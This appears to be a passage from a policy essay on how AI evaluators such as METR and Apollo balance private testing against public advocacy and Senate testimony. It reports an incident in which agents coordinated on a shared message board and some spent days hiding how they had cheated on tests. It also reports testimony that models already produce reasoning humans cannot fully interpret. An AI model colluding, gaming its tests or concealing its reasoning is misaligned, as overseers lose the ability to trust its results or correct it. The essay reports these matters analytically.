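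MSF has sometimes recommended policy as well as reporting what its staff saw. During the Rwandan genocide in 1994, it called for armed intervention on the ground that doctors can't stop a genocide. A doctor who saw people killed can report that, but may know little about whether sending soldiers would succeed.

AI evaluation probably needs both quiet organisations and outspoken ones. A quiet evaluator might persuade a company to show her its worst incident and fix the cause within a week. An outspoken one gives the company a reason to listen to her, because the alternative is a public scandal. One organisation would struggle to do both jobs for long, since companies would worry that it might publicise whatever they showed it in private.

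But the arrangement works less well when those being examined can choose their examiner. A company with something to hide will admit the quiet evaluator and exclude the outspoken one. The outspoken evaluator can still test public models and study incidents that affect outsiders, but she has no source inside the company unless an employee comes forward, whereas MSF can often learn about abuses from its own patients. The quiet evaluator has no legal right of access to an AI company equivalent to the ICRC's right to visit prisoners of war. She would therefore need to publish her conditions for breaking silence before she started, as the ICRC does, and the company would have to accept them in the contract.

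METR is between the two, since it publishes its conclusions but says little else about what it sees inside the companies.

### What evaluators tell governments

AI evaluators already recommend policy as well as report findings. METR lists five submissions to US government bodies between June 2023 and March 2025, on subjects from AI accountability to reporting requirements for developers. The last, *Response to Request for Information* (2025), answered the White House's request for ideas for its AI Action Plan. It began with evidence, including that the length of tasks AI systems could do had grown more than a hundredfold in five years, from a few seconds of an expert's work to over 30 minutes. It then recommended that the government help companies improve their security, lead the creation of standards for measuring dangerous abilities, measure how far AI was automating research, and prepare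 for possible intervention.

METR worded much of this carefully. It suggested that officials "consider" requiring outside oversight of the largest training runs "as future circumstances may warrant", which leaves the government to decide when oversight is warranted. These were still recommendations, and the evidence about task length could not establish on its own that oversight was worthwhile.

Two evaluators testified at the Senate hearing on September 30, 2026. One was METR's president, Chris Painter, who wrote in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026) that policymakers needed "reliable, factual information about what we have actually observed". He then described METR's findings on the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents, and roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages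 and files. Some then spent days trying to hide how they had cheated on their tests. In Pielke's terms, Painter was mostly a science arbiter that day. But METR had also urged companies to track such incidents and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, went further in his testimony. He asked Congress to consider requiring developers to accept embedded evaluators, as well as better monitoring and human-readable records of models' reasoning (summarised in LaCasse, *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*). He had evidence for the last proposal. When Gallego asked how far AI systems were from communicating in ways humans could no longer clearly interpret, Hobbhahn answered, "Minus 12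 months." He said researchers studying an OpenAI model the year before had already seen reasoning that people could not fully understand.

Apollo could profit from two of these proposals, because it supplies evaluators and sells Watcher, which monitors AI coding agents. This doesn't make his advice wrong, and few people know more than he does about models that deceive their developers. But a senator should know about the product and ask someone who wouldn't profit from it whether the law needs to require monitoring.

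Other organisations have joined campaigns. On September 16, 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, and many others wrote to Senate leaders to demand binding standards and mandatory independent audits. FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit that has also tested companies' models, signed the letter, which says that America's AI companies "cannot be trusted with setting the rules that protect public safety" (ARI, 2026). FAR.AI can still test one of those companies fairly, but a company that gets a bad result can now answer that its evaluator had condemned it in advance. A letter that asked only for mandatory audits would have given the company less basis for that objection.

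### Speaking in a personal capacity

Staff at evaluation organizations often speak for themselves rather than for their employers. Cotra published her proposal for evidence transparency as her own view, and a member of METR's policy staff signed the AI Evaluator Forum's letter. Cotra was also due to brief senators privately in September, alongside Geoffrey Hinton and the physicist Max Tegmark, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*.

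A label such as "in a personal capacity" clearly tells readers that the employer has not approved the opinion. Journalists then can't fairly report Cotra's policy preferences as METR's. The label also lets colleagues disagree in public, so an organisation doesn't have to find a position everyone can accept.

Even with the label, readers know that an evaluator's opinions get attention partly because of her work. Senators would be much less likely to invite a private citizen with the same opinions but no experience testing AI systems. If an embedded evaluator writes under the label that companies should slow down, readers may still guess that she has seen something alarming, even if she formed the opinion years ago. Cotra dealt with this well when she wrote about METR's November assessment. She said that she had seen only the public version, which was more informative than the label would have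 been.

Signing a policy letter in a personal capacity does not protect an evaluator's tests from bias, because she has the same hopes when she grades transcripts at work. Her employer could let her sign but keep her off tests whose results might decide what happens to the policy she supports.

Senior staff find it harder to separate their personal views from their organisation's. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, has used her own account on a discussion forum to explain why METR must compete with AI companies for staff, writing in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that "we prioritise independence and trustworthiness". This is unlikely to mislead anyone, but a reader who saw her argue for a law from the same account would have trouble telling whether METR supported it. Britain bars senior civil servants from taking part in national politics but allows many junior ones to do so. Evaluators could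 also distinguish by rank, treating anything a chief executive says about AI policy as the organisation's position.

The number of employees who sign a letter also affects what readers can infer about their organisation. If 3 of METR's roughly 35 employees signed a letter calling for a pause, readers would learn little about METR. If 25 signed it, readers could reasonably conclude that the organisation wanted a pause, even though the label on each signature would be accurate.

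The best test of a label that marks staff opinions as personal is whether staff could also use it to express the opposite opinion. Suppose an evaluator's employees may sign letters calling for a slowdown in AI development, but anyone who publicly opposed one would be taken off important projects. The opinions that outsiders hear would then be the organisation's own, even if they were labelled personal. An employer could show that the freedom is real by publishing its rule on outside statements and applying it equally to opinions it dislikes.

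Some people leave the role. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) said he had resigned from OpenAI partly because he had lost confidence in the company and partly "so I could speak more freely". Nobody can now mistake his opinions for OpenAI's, but he no longer sees what happens inside the company, so his knowledge of it will become less current each year.
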